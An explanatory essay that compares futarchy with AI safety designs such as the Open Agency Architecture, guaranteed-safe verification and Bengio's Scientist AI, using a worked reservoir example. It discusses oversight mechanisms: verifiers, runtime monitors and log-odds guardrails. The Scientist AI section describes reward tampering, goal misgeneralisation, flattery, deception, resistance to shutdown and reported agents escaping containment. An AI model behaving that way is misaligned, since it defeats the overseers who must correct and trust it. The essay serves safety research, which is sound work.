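# AI safety designs in which people set preferences and AI models predict consequences, compared with futarchy

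## What futarchy is and how AI designs divide the same work

Futarchy is a form of government in which people vote on a measure of success and betting markets forecast which policies will raise it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it in 2000. Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement. Traders would bet on what measured welfare would be with and without each proposed policy, and a policy would become law if the market price for welfare with it were clearly higher than the price without it. No country uses futarchy, though some online organisations now run small versions.

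Several proposals for safe AI divide the work as futarchy does. People state what they want or will not accept, an AI model predicts what each possible action would lead to, and a fixed rule uses both to choose an action. Critics have had more than twenty years to find futarchy's failures, and some of those failures do not depend on the predictions coming from a market, so people who build or evaluate these AI systems can learn from them.

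### Hanson's proposal

According to the retrospective essay *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson first posted the core idea of futarchy on 25 April 1996, before it had that name, under the label "decision markets". These are speculative markets whose prices estimate an outcome given that somebody makes a particular decision. Hanson's manifesto *Futarchy* (2000) applied the idea to government, and a much longer paper followed a month later. Hanson revised that paper in 2007, and the *Journal of Political Philosophy* printed the final version in 2013.

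*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) starts from three assumptions: democracies fail largely because they do not gather the information that people already have, speculative markets gather information better than any other general institution that we know of, and we can tell rich and happy nations from poor and miserable ones after the fact. The third assumption matters more than it seems to, because paying out the bets requires a number that measures how well the nation did.

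In futarchy, elected representatives define the measure of national welfare. This measure is an example of an objective, which is whatever people supply to define what counts as good or unacceptable. Hanson calls it GDP+, and its simplest version is a long-run average of the square root of each year's GDP, with later years discounted by a few per cent annually. The square root makes each extra dollar count for less as a country gets richer. Representatives could then add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality or happiness. Traders would buy and sell an asset whose payout depends on measured welfare. If welfare came out at 0.127 on a scale from zero to one, each asset would convert into 0.127 shares of, for example, an index fund.

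### A reservoir before a storm

A smaller decision shows the machinery better than a national one. A water authority must choose between releasing water early from its reservoir and holding it. A storm may arrive at the weekend. An early release would make room for the storm water, but it would also send more water down a river already high with snowmelt. Holding spares the river now and leaves less room later. The authority wants to avoid a serious flood. (The figures in what follows are invented.)

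The closest example Hanson gives is a central bank. The government publishes a formula for a good economic outcome, and each week traders in three markets buy and sell an asset that pays according to the formula. Trades in the first market count only if the bank raises interest rates that week, trades in the second only if it lowers them, and trades in the third only if it does neither. If the price in the first or second market stays above the price in the third all week, the bank raises or lowers rates accordingly. The water authority needs only two such markets.

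First, the authority's elected board sets the objective of avoiding a serious flood, which it defines as a reading above six metres on the gauge at the town bridge before the end of May. A real board would probably also give some weight to summer water supply, but this example uses one outcome to keep the arithmetic short. An exchange then issues an asset that pays $1 if no serious flood occurs and nothing if one does. It opens a release market and a hold market in this asset, and cancels every trade in the market for the option that the authority does not take.

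Suppose the asset costs 90 cents in the release market, and a hydrologist believes that after a release the river would stay below the line 95 times in 100. She buys one. If the authority holds the water, the exchange returns her 90 cents. If it releases and the town stays dry, she collects a dollar and is 10 cents up; if it releases and the town floods, she loses her 90 cents. Given a release, her average gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 cents, so she keeps buying, and her buying pushes the price towards 95 cents. Someone with a gloomier view sells to her. In general, a buyer at price q expects to gain

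P(release) × [P(no flood | release) − q]

which is zero exactly when q equals the buyer's own probability of no flood given a release. The chance that the authority will release makes the expected gain larger or smaller, but it does not move the price at which the gain vanishes. Cancelling the trades on the other option therefore turns an ordinary price into a conditional forecast: the probability of an outcome given that somebody takes an action, including whatever the taking of it reveals.

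By Friday the release market stands at 92 cents and the hold market at 85, which implies flood risks of 8 and 15 per cent. Now the authority applies its decision rule, the fixed procedure that turns forecasts and an objective into a choice. Hanson's rule for a nation is to adopt a new policy N over the status quo Q when the markets clearly show

E[W | N] > E[W | Q]

where W is measured welfare and E its expected value. For the reservoir, W is 1 without a serious flood and 0 with one, releasing is N, holding is Q, and 0.92 beats 0.85. The authority opens the gates.

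"Clearly" needs a definition because prices also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to rivers. In one of Hanson's examples, a company dismisses its chief executive if the highest offer to buy its stock in the "dismiss" market exceeds the lowest offer to sell in the "keep" market for 90 per cent of the last week of a quarter. For national laws, he sketches a stricter test that requires a price gap of at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. He also adds a veto, under which a proposal fails if another market clearly forecasts that it would lower welfare, as representatives will define welfare a year later. This lets people who spot a mistake in the current measure stop a bad decision by betting that representatives will correct the mistake. The water authority has five days, so it might look only at the final 24 hours of trading.

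In June the authority checks the gauge record to determine whether the exchange pays the holders of release assets. This is settlement, the later comparison of a forecast with what happened and the reward or correction that follows. The 92-cent price can now be checked against a result, but the 85-cent price never can be, because nobody held the water back.

### Putting an AI model in the market's place

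Very little of this procedure requires a market. The authority needs a predictor, the part of a system that forecasts outcomes, and it could just as well give an AI model the gauge readings, snow surveys and weather forecasts and ask for the same two probabilities. The board's definition of a serious flood and the rule for choosing can stay word for word as they were. (The authority could also keep the market and let AI models trade in it, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has suggested.)

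Futarchy and the AI designs give different reasons to expect a good forecast. Traders aim for accuracy because errors cost them money. A developer creates a comparable pressure by training a model on a proper scoring rule, a formula for paying forecasters under which reporting one's true belief earns the most on average. One such formula pays 1 − (x − r)², where r is the reported probability of no flood and x is 1 if the town stays dry and 0 if it floods. A forecaster who believes 0.92 and reports 0.92 earns 0.9264 on average. Reporting 0.99 instead lowers the average to 0.9215, and reporting less than 0.92 lowers it too. In training, the model's internal numbers are adjusted according to its score instead of a payment being made, and the score is based on past floods instead of a market's settlement.

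An AI system may also contain a world model, an explicit or learned description of how the world responds to actions, which it uses to predict consequences. For the reservoir, this would cover how fast the gates discharge, how long water takes to reach the bridge and how much snow is left to melt. Hydrologists who trade in a market keep such descriptions in their heads or on their laptops, and the exchange receives only their offers.

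Three families of AI design would handle the choice as follows:

- Under the Open Agency Architecture, people and AI models would build a world model of the river that engineers can understand, the board would write its flood limit as a specification (a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a system must or must not bring about), and a plan for the gates would go ahead only after software had proved that it meets the specification within the model.
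- Scientist AI would have a predictor, trained to have no stake in the outcome, estimate the risk of a serious flood after a release, and a guardrail (a check that blocks an action when its predicted risk of harm is too high) would stop the release if the estimate passed the board's limit.
- An approval-based planner would predict how highly an evaluator, such as the authority's chief engineer or a learned model of that engineer, would rate each option, and would pick the one with the higher predicted rating.

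The approval-based planner divides the work least cleanly, because the engineer's rating combines what the engineer wants with what they expect the river to do. The Open Agency Architecture is closest to Hanson's proposal. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 post by davidad, introduced the plan, which has since grown into the British research programme Safeguarded AI. A reply to the post proposes starting in worlds far simpler than ours with "futarchy-style decision-making schemes", in which forecasters predict the outcomes of actions and a wider group of stakeholders says what those outcomes are worth.

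### What the split is for

Hanson complains that existing governments ignore people who know better. Hanson argues in the futarchy manifesto that bad policies usually had informed critics beforehand, but that putting those critics in charge would not help for long, because they might serve their own interests and would eventually no longer be the relevant experts. In a betting market, no one has to pick the experts. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, and people who overrate their own knowledge lose money until they stop. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described every decision as a matter of combining information and values. Futarchy uses betting markets for the information and leaves the values to voters, who need the least expertise on that question.

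The evidence for the forecasting half is decent. In studies that Hanson cites, betting markets came closer than major national polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and they beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales in 6 cases out of 8. But nobody had tied a decision to those prices. The Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to doing so in 1996, when traders' prices always implied that at least one other Republican could expect a larger share of the vote against Bill Clinton than Bob Dole, the eventual nominee, but those prices only provided information. These results don't show whether prices stay accurate when they determine a decision, and trials of that are recent. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, a research note from the digital-asset firm Galaxy, counted $50.5 million under the control of decision markets in October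 2026, across 22 DAOs, organisations that manage shared funds through software on a blockchain.

AI designers split the work this way for two reasons. The first is to keep people in charge of the goals. In davidad's design, some AI services help human stakeholders express what they want, and separate services model the world. *AI Safety* (2026), which sets Scientist AI within a wider safety architecture, describes an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. A predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty, and a separate layer compares the estimates with limits set in advance. A water authority with such a system could become more cautious by cutting its acceptable flood risk from 10 per cent to 5, without changing the predictor.

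The second hope is that people can check forecasts independently of any goal. For example, they can check whether floods occurred on about 10 per cent of the occasions when the model put the risk near 10 per cent. Engineers who disagree about whether to release water can still agree on that count. A single AI system trained end to end to "manage the reservoir well" produces only an action, so if the town floods, the authority cannot easily tell whether the system misjudged the river or gave more weight to something other than the town. Eric Drexler similarly argues in *The Open Agency Model* that when organisations take on tasks like building a factory or developing a drug, the need for accountability is a reason not to merge planning, deciding, acting and auditing into one opaque process.

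Futarchy and the AI designs share a structure but respond to different worries. Hanson worries about ignorance, so he lets forecasters keep whatever motives they have and relies on payment to make them accurate. Each trader has little influence over policy and a great deal over personal winnings, so he argues that even rich and selfish speculators would back a policy that hurts the rich if they expected it to raise measured welfare. If a single AI model supplied the whole forecast and had come to prefer some outcomes over others, it could act on that preference by distorting a number, and no rival trader would be there to correct it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central danger. Bengio and colleagues think that training on human writing, and then on human approval, can give a model aims that no designer specified,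 so they try to train a predictor that has no aims and to put any pursuit of goals into separate code that people can audit.

### Five tasks, and a futarchy failure for each

A system of this kind must perform five tasks, whether it uses a market or an AI model, and futarchy has a known way of failing at each.

1. State the objective. Traders back whatever raises measured welfare, so decisions can widen the gap between the measure and real welfare, one of thirty-three objections that Hanson lists himself.
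2. Forecast the effects of each action. Conditional prices favour policies whose adoption would signal good conditions, even when the policies do harm, according to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*.
3. Get honest forecasts. In some decision markets a fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse option chosen, a result of Othman and Sandholm that *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) recounts.
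4. Check the predictor. Traders who wrongly talk down a proposal until it fails never lose money on it, because the exchange cancels their bets.
5. Choose. The gap between two prices may be noise, a problem for which Hanson proposes a statistical test in *Futarchy Details*.

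## Checking plans against a world model and a specification: the Open Agency Architecture

In the Open Agency Architecture, the main test is a proof about the plan, which must succeed before anyone carries the plan out. Futarchy tests its forecasts only after the decision, when the bets pay out.

davidad, whose full name is David Dalrymple, designed the architecture for something far bigger than a dam: an AI system that could help humanity out of a period of acute risk without creating worse risks of its own. The steps are the same for a reservoir, and easier to follow.

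### From a model of the river to an approved plan

In the earlier example the storm was only days away. Proofs take longer to prepare, so suppose that the water authority starts in autumn. It wants a policy for the whole flood season, meaning a rule that gives a gate setting for every combination of water level, snowpack and weather forecast. (The figures are again invented.)

Hydrologists and AI systems first build the world model. The AI systems write most of it, and people review it much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system records every edit, who has checked it, and any disagreements the experts have left unresolved. Some of the AI systems search for events that the model allows but that would astonish a hydrologist, such as the river rising at the bridge before any rain has fallen. The hydrologist then decides whether the model is wrong.

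Other AI systems help stakeholders express what they want in the language of the model. The town wants no serious floods, farmers want water in August, and a power company wants to run its turbines. Some of these systems also search for outcomes that satisfy everything written so far but that people would still hate. The flood limit becomes a firm requirement. The other wishes can be stated roughly, because davidad thinks the design can succeed without capturing very much of what people value.

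Next, an AI system learns a policy by trial and error inside the model, while a simulator generates ways the current policy could go wrong. The system repeats this for several weightings of the stakeholders' wishes. A solver works out what each stakeholder would gain from each policy and picks a compromise in which no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. A model checker, which is software that works through the behaviour a model allows, must establish a bound on how often the policy could break the flood limit. AI can suggest where the checker should look first, and bad suggestions slow the check but cannot make its answer wrong.

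Finally, the stakeholders read a report that compares the policy with what would happen without it, and they vote on whether to use the policy. In Hanson's design, market prices determine this choice. In davidad's, people decide twice, once on the goals and once on the finished plan, so a board that had overlooked something in its flood limit would get another chance to notice. If the vote passes, the policy runs for a limited time, with narrow controllers doing quick jobs such as moving a gate.

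The plan depends on several bets. Scientists must be able to write a model that is accurate enough for the job and that people understand as well as they understand existing science. Someone must find features of that model which, if kept near zero, make a catastrophe very unlikely. Proof methods must also improve soon enough. davidad expects that if any of these bets fails, people will notice before deployment, and the attempt will fail without causing a catastrophe. That is convincing for the proof methods, because nothing is deployed without a proof. It is less convincing for the model, because every reviewer could miss a mistake in it and the proof would still succeed.

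### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a wider family of designs with the same core. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. Ordinary testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They compare relying on it to building bridges before engineers had a good theory of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

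The reservoir's world model would have to cover rainfall and the chance that a gate jams, as well as the gates, the river and the snow. Decades of records give good odds for heavy rain in March, so the model can use probabilities there. There may be no good odds for how fast an unusually deep snowpack melts, so the model would give only a range, say 2 to 5 centimetres a day, without assigning probabilities to the rates within it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics are higher still. A river authority could realistically hope for an audited causal model.

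The specification might require the probability that the gauge at the town bridge passes six metres this season to be below 1 per cent. It could also cap the flow through the gates. It must be possible to satisfy the specification completely, so that the AI system has no reason to go further once a policy meets it. Hanson's rule has no such stopping point because it always selects the option with higher expected welfare.

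The verifier then has to prove that

P_m(serious flood | do(π)) < 0.01 for every model m in M

where π is the policy and M is the set of river models that the engineers consider possible, one for each melt rate in the range. The do(π) means that the authority imposes the policy from outside, so the number leaves out anything that the choice of policy would reveal about the weather. Suppose the flood probability is 0.3 per cent at the slowest melt rate, rises steadily, and reaches 0.8 per cent at the fastest. The proof succeeds. If a glaciologist then persuades the engineers to allow for 6 centimetres a day, where the probability is 1.4 per cent, the proof fails and the AI system has to look for a more cautious policy.

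Not every verifier would give a proof like this. Dalrymple and colleagues list eleven levels, ranging from no quantitative guarantee through various kinds of testing to a proof short enough for people to check. They count only the top three as strong. One of the weaker levels gives an estimate that would become correct if the computer ran forever, so a water authority would have no guarantee that the estimate was accurate before a storm arrived.

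A limit can also prove impossible to meet. On the Friday before the storm, releasing water left a flood risk of 8 per cent and holding it left 15, so a verifier with a 1 per cent limit would have rejected both plans. Futarchy would still have picked the better of the two. Any design that approves plans against a limit therefore needs a rule for cases where none passes.

### What the proof leaves open

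The proof shows that the policy keeps the flood risk below 1 per cent in every model in M, but it does not show that the real river behaves like any of them. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee for the software, but it covered only the program's internal design. It did not rule out a failed landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the program.

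Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for mistakes in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification over n steps, then the policy should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a season lasts 120 days and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong each day, it holds for the whole season with probability 0.9999¹²⁰, or about 98.8 per cent. The 1.2 per cent chance that it fails is larger than the 1 per cent flood risk that the specification allows. If any failure of the model could end in a flood, the authority can promise only that the flood risk is no more than about 2.2 per cent. Nobody can prove the value of ε, so engineers have to estimate it from the model's track record and their own judgement.

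A proof accounts for this kind of doubt only if the modellers wrote it down, whereas a market does so automatically. A trader who distrusts her own model of the river offers a lower price, so her doubt affects the forecast, although nobody can inspect how.

For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor that compares measurements with the model while the system runs. If the river behaves in ways that the model rules out, a backup takes over, because operators can't simply switch off a dam. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, describes a version that also makes the proofs easier. The AI system may run the gates only while a simpler, more cautious controller could still bring the reservoir back to a safe level. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead, and the simple controller takes over if those steps would take the reservoir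 past the point of recovery. This check still depends on the model, but only on its predictions for the next few hours, which hydrologists know far better than the whole season.

The same defence addresses the worry that a very capable AI system could hide something harmful inside a plan that passes every check. It proposes requiring a second proof that the plan is the only one that solves the problem. The AI system could then influence the world only by choosing whether to give that plan or refuse to answer. Few real problems have only one solution, though, and choosing a gate policy certainly isn't one of them. The defence therefore allows a looser version, which limits the AI system's freedom to choose between solutions.

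### Objections to the model

The researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Others doubt that anyone could write a large enough model.

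The defenders answer that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the thermometer reads 12 or 49. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, people can show that a virus cannot infect humans by checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. A model with wider ranges is more likely to contain the truth, but it will also reject more good plans.

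Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can challenge them. I think this is their best point, because the glaciologist with a different melt rate can find the rate used in the model and dispute it.

They also argue that an AI system can only be dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that an accurate enough model of the world is possible. But the AI system's own model might be unreadable to humans, and davidad's design needs a model that people understand.

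People are harder to model than rivers, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They propose listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and having the verifier check the policy against each possibility. Suppose farmers upstream have private gates. If the model includes the possibility that they all open their gates on the worst night of the year, perhaps no policy can keep the flood risk below 1 per cent. Assuming that at most half will do so may make a proof possible, but that proof won't cover a night when more than half do.

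*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes much of this. It recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. This greatly limits the design for anyone who hopes to use it as Hanson would use futarchy, because the effects of a tax law or a school reform depend almost entirely on how people respond. A verifier cannot check a plan until someone writes down a theory of those effects, whereas traders can bet on them without one.

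Unknown software flaws pose a different problem. A commenter on Dickson's essay asks how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an undiscovered bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would need a description of every system the program might interact with, including flaws nobody has found. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in the same discussion that engineers should rebuild important systems so that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break them. This would help only with the systems that somebody rebuilds, which leaves out the old database server. Omohundro also accepts that the transition could bring great hardship and loss of life.

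### From Safeguarded AI to a toolkit for proofs

Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), replaced davidad's draft in early 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) put the budget at £59 million and listed nine teams working on applications. One Oxford team planned to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the British power grid.

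The programme had also set aside £18 million to train AI models to use its tools, but ARIA cancelled that part just before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from 28 November 2025, davidad said that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, and that ordinary commercial progress would probably soon supply most of the skills ARIA had meant to pay for. Even if ARIA had gone ahead, davidad thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won the money.

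Nora Ammann, who worked on the programme with davidad and now directs it, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also gives a political reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now tries to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. davidad had already suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, partly because results come faster in software and AI may leave little time.

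The new plan keeps some of the original division of labour. Under it, the programme funds research on how groups of people can agree on acceptable risks, and on tools that help them check a specification for gaps. Ammann's list of possible applications includes water operations. But the programme is no longer working towards universal gatekeepers, the part of the original plan that would have determined which actions powerful AI systems may take.

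### Why code is easier than a town

Software proofs have advanced quickly. In late 2025 the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reported a test in which AI models had to write programs and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a language built for this purpose, but only 27 per cent in Lean, a more general proof language.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the verification company Theorem. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude turned existing tests, which run a library on huge numbers of inputs, into precise specifications. It then proved that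 the code would not crash under stated conditions, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, the news agency RBC-Ukraine reported in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software").

None of this required anyone to trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if an AI model hallucinates when writing proofs, because a small, reliable checker rejects the bad ones and makes the model try again. davidad's architecture likewise relies on a trusted checker to accept or reject what an untrusted AI system proposes.

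The software projects had an exact description of the thing they wanted to prove something about, which a water authority would not have. Claude's proofs concern the compiled code itself, and the programs were single-threaded, written for one type of processor, and run in a modelled version of Linux. Even there, Anthropic limits the guarantee to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. The goal was also easy to state, since programmers agree on what a crash is. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that when Google DeepMind tried its own proof system on old versions of the messaging protocol Signal, their known flaws blocked the proofs. A mistake in a model of a town would not block a proof and may take years of floods to find. By then, people may have read about the new gate policy and built houses closer to the river.

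An AI system could plausibly prove today that the program controlling the reservoir's gates never opens them beyond a set limit. To prove that the town won't flood, it would also need models of the snow, the river and the farmers' behaviour. Dickson expected this, arguing that AI would help with proofs but that many of the greatest difficulties lay in the earlier steps of modelling and specification. The defenders reply that AI can help with those steps too, by drafting models and finding counterexamples for experts to judge. Ammann lists several open questions for the programme, including how fast these methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields. ARIA's funding for the programme ends in 2027.

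## Using a predictor that has no goals: Scientist AI

The verifier in davidad's design needs a world model that people can read, which rules out most questions about how a town will behave. Scientist AI would learn its model from text and measurements, so it could estimate the probability that a given number of farmers will open their gates on the worst night of the year. The water authority would get this estimate instead of a proof, and could rely on it only if the system had no incentive to distort it.

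The idea comes from a group around Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) described it without equations. That June, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio and colleagues presented the mathematics in their July 2026 safety case.

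### Where unwanted goals come from

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues explain how training on human writing and then on rewards could give a model unwanted goals. Human writing is full of people who want to survive and who sometimes lie to get their way, and a model that imitates it may pick up the same drives. Training on rewards can teach a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterward. In an experiment they cite, an agent earned a reward by collecting a coin that usually lay at the end of a video-game level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

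A more capable agent might work out that its reward is a number in a computer's memory and try to take control of that number. The 2025 proposal compares this agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish until it is strong enough to take the fish. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

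The proposal divides dangerous agency into intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI system. Their design keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. A Scientist AI can only return probabilities and keeps no memory between questions, and its training should give it no goals.

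In the Scientist AI proposal, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A program that sorts photographs of rivers into "flooded" and "dry" has no goal in this sense. It would have a preference if its developer gave the flooded photographs twice their proper weight.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

In the first stage, software rewrites the training data, labelling each record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as factual observations. Almost everything else is recorded as something that someone said, with the source and date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a flat-earth website that says the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset would record that the website said this in 2025, which is true whether or not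 the claim is. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can be turned into a true record that someone said it.

For the reservoir, the gauge's own log would be an observation, and a manufacturer's statement that its gates never jam would be a claim. Suppose that the predictor starts by giving this claim an even chance of being true. (The reservoir figures are again invented.) A manufacturer whose gates never jam would say so 95 per cent of the time, and one whose gates do jam would say the same thing 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule,

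P(gates never jam | manufacturer's claim) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

so the claim barely changes the estimate. Now an independent inspector says the same thing. If the inspector would say it 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false, the probability rises to about 91 per cent. A model that only imitated these documents would learn that people who write about the gates tend to say they never jam.

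Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all training data would consist of claims, so the predictor might learn what people say about a school reform without learning to judge whether the reform worked. To address this, Bengio and colleagues require the system to treat "X is true" as one possible cause whenever somebody claims X, and to estimate the probability that X is true. They expect facts to explain claims well, because a single fact about the gates can account for what the manufacturer, the inspector and the operators all wrote.

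This argument is convincing for gates, which people can inspect. But on subjects where most writers share the same mistake, that mistake might explain the documents about as well as the truth would. The safety case treats the usefulness of facts as an assumption for experiments to test, and does not guarantee that the system would arrive at moral truths. It specifies what the relabelling software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm.

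### Predicting with explanations

In the second stage, developers train a neural network to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that results from starting with a wide range of theories about the world and reweighting each by how well it explains the data. The gate calculation did this with two theories. The full version would cover every statement that anyone could ask the system about, and theories that take longer to write down would start with less weight. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that this lower starting weight would help keep out theories with hidden goals, because instructions for pursuing a goal make a theory longer. Ten extra bits of such instructions would cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

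Nobody can calculate such a posterior exactly, but more computing power should bring the network closer to it. The posterior gives only one correct probability for each properly posed question, so a predictor that matched it could not choose among equally good answers based on their effects.

The network can answer immediately or work through explanations first. For the slower method, a second model called the explainer proposes hidden causes that might matter, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. When the authority asks about the flood risk after a release, the explainer might suggest that debris has partly blocked the channel under the town bridge. Suppose the predictor gives this a 10 per cent chance, and puts the flood risk at 35 per cent with the debris and 5 per cent without it. The overall risk is then

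0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.08

or the same 8 per cent that the release market gave. The engineers also learn where the number came from, so they can send somebody to look under the bridge.

Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, the predictor will almost never be confident when the true posterior is uncertain, at least on the questions users typically ask. It could still be overconfident about a very unusual question, such as one from an authority facing the deepest snowpack on record.

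### Training without regard to consequences

The most important safety requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that no training signal may depend on the effects of the predictor's deployed answers. Developers must not reward the predictor, penalise it or choose it over another version because of those effects. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

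Training on human ratings breaks this rule, because a rating is an effect that an answer has on its reader. If the chief engineer has already decided to hold the water, an inaccurate forecast that holding is safe may earn a higher rating than an accurate one. A model trained on many such ratings would learn to tell engineers what they hope to hear. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes flattery as the mild form of this problem, and deception and resistance to being shut down as the severe forms. Scoring a model on past floods does not reward it for pleasing anyone, because its answers can't change what the river did in 1997.

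Bengio and colleagues' rule also forbids choosing between versions of the predictor by how accurate their forecasts were in use, although this looks like ordinary quality control. Suppose the authority trains two versions, uses each for one winter, and keeps the more accurate one. That version might have won because its alarming forecasts always led the authority to release water early, which kept the river low and easy to predict. The authority may still add each winter's gauge readings to the data for a later training run.

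Futarchy does the opposite, because it pays traders according to what happens after they trade. Under the rule, developers would lose a useful way to compare models, and they could still defeat its purpose without noticing. For example, a company that replaced its predictor after every bad winter with one trained using different settings would gradually favour predictors whose forecasts had convenient effects.

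Bengio and colleagues state the requirement mathematically in terms of swaps between futures that the starting assumptions treat as equally likely. Training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by such a swap. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast for "up" becomes the real chance of "up" as long as it is from 1/4 to 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 5 could forecast 3/4 whenever the number was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above, and still be correct each time.

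Up and down are mirror images in this example, so a predictor that ignores consequences must satisfy

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

where Q is the forecast and z is the current number. The predictor that steers towards 5 forecasts 3/4 when the number is 3, so at −3 it would have to forecast 1/4. It forecasts 3/4 there too, and so fails the condition. A predictor that steers towards zero passes, however, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many symmetries of this kind a real problem has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also require the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway, and they admit that it would be hard to test from outside.

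### The guardrail in numbers

In the third stage, auditable code called the scaffold surrounds the predictor, asks it questions and decides whether to release its answers. The scaffold can also decide whether to allow actions that another AI system proposes. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that if several forecasts would each come true once published, the scaffold has to choose among them.

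Before the scaffold releases an answer or allows an action, the guardrail asks the predictor for two probabilities of harm, one if the system acts and one if it abstains. In the safety case, the guardrail compares them in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). It blocks the action if

log-odds(harm if the system acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose.

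Suppose that abstaining carries a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, which is −6.91 in log-odds. An action with a 1 per cent chance of harm has log-odds of −4.60, a rise of about 2.3. An action with a 0.2 per cent chance has log-odds of −6.21, a rise of about 0.7. With α set to 1, the guardrail blocks the first action and allows the second.

A threshold of 1 lets an action multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7, whatever the starting odds. From a starting risk of 0.1 per cent, this allows a rise to about 0.27 per cent. The same threshold can allow a much larger rise when the starting risk is higher. Suppose the water authority's default is to release water, with a flood risk of 8 per cent, and holding the water carries a risk of 15 per cent. Holding it adds only 0.71 to the log-odds, so the guardrail would allow it even though the flood risk nearly doubles. The 2025 version compares the probability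 of harm with a limit, so a limit of 10 per cent would block holding the water. A designer may want to use both tests.

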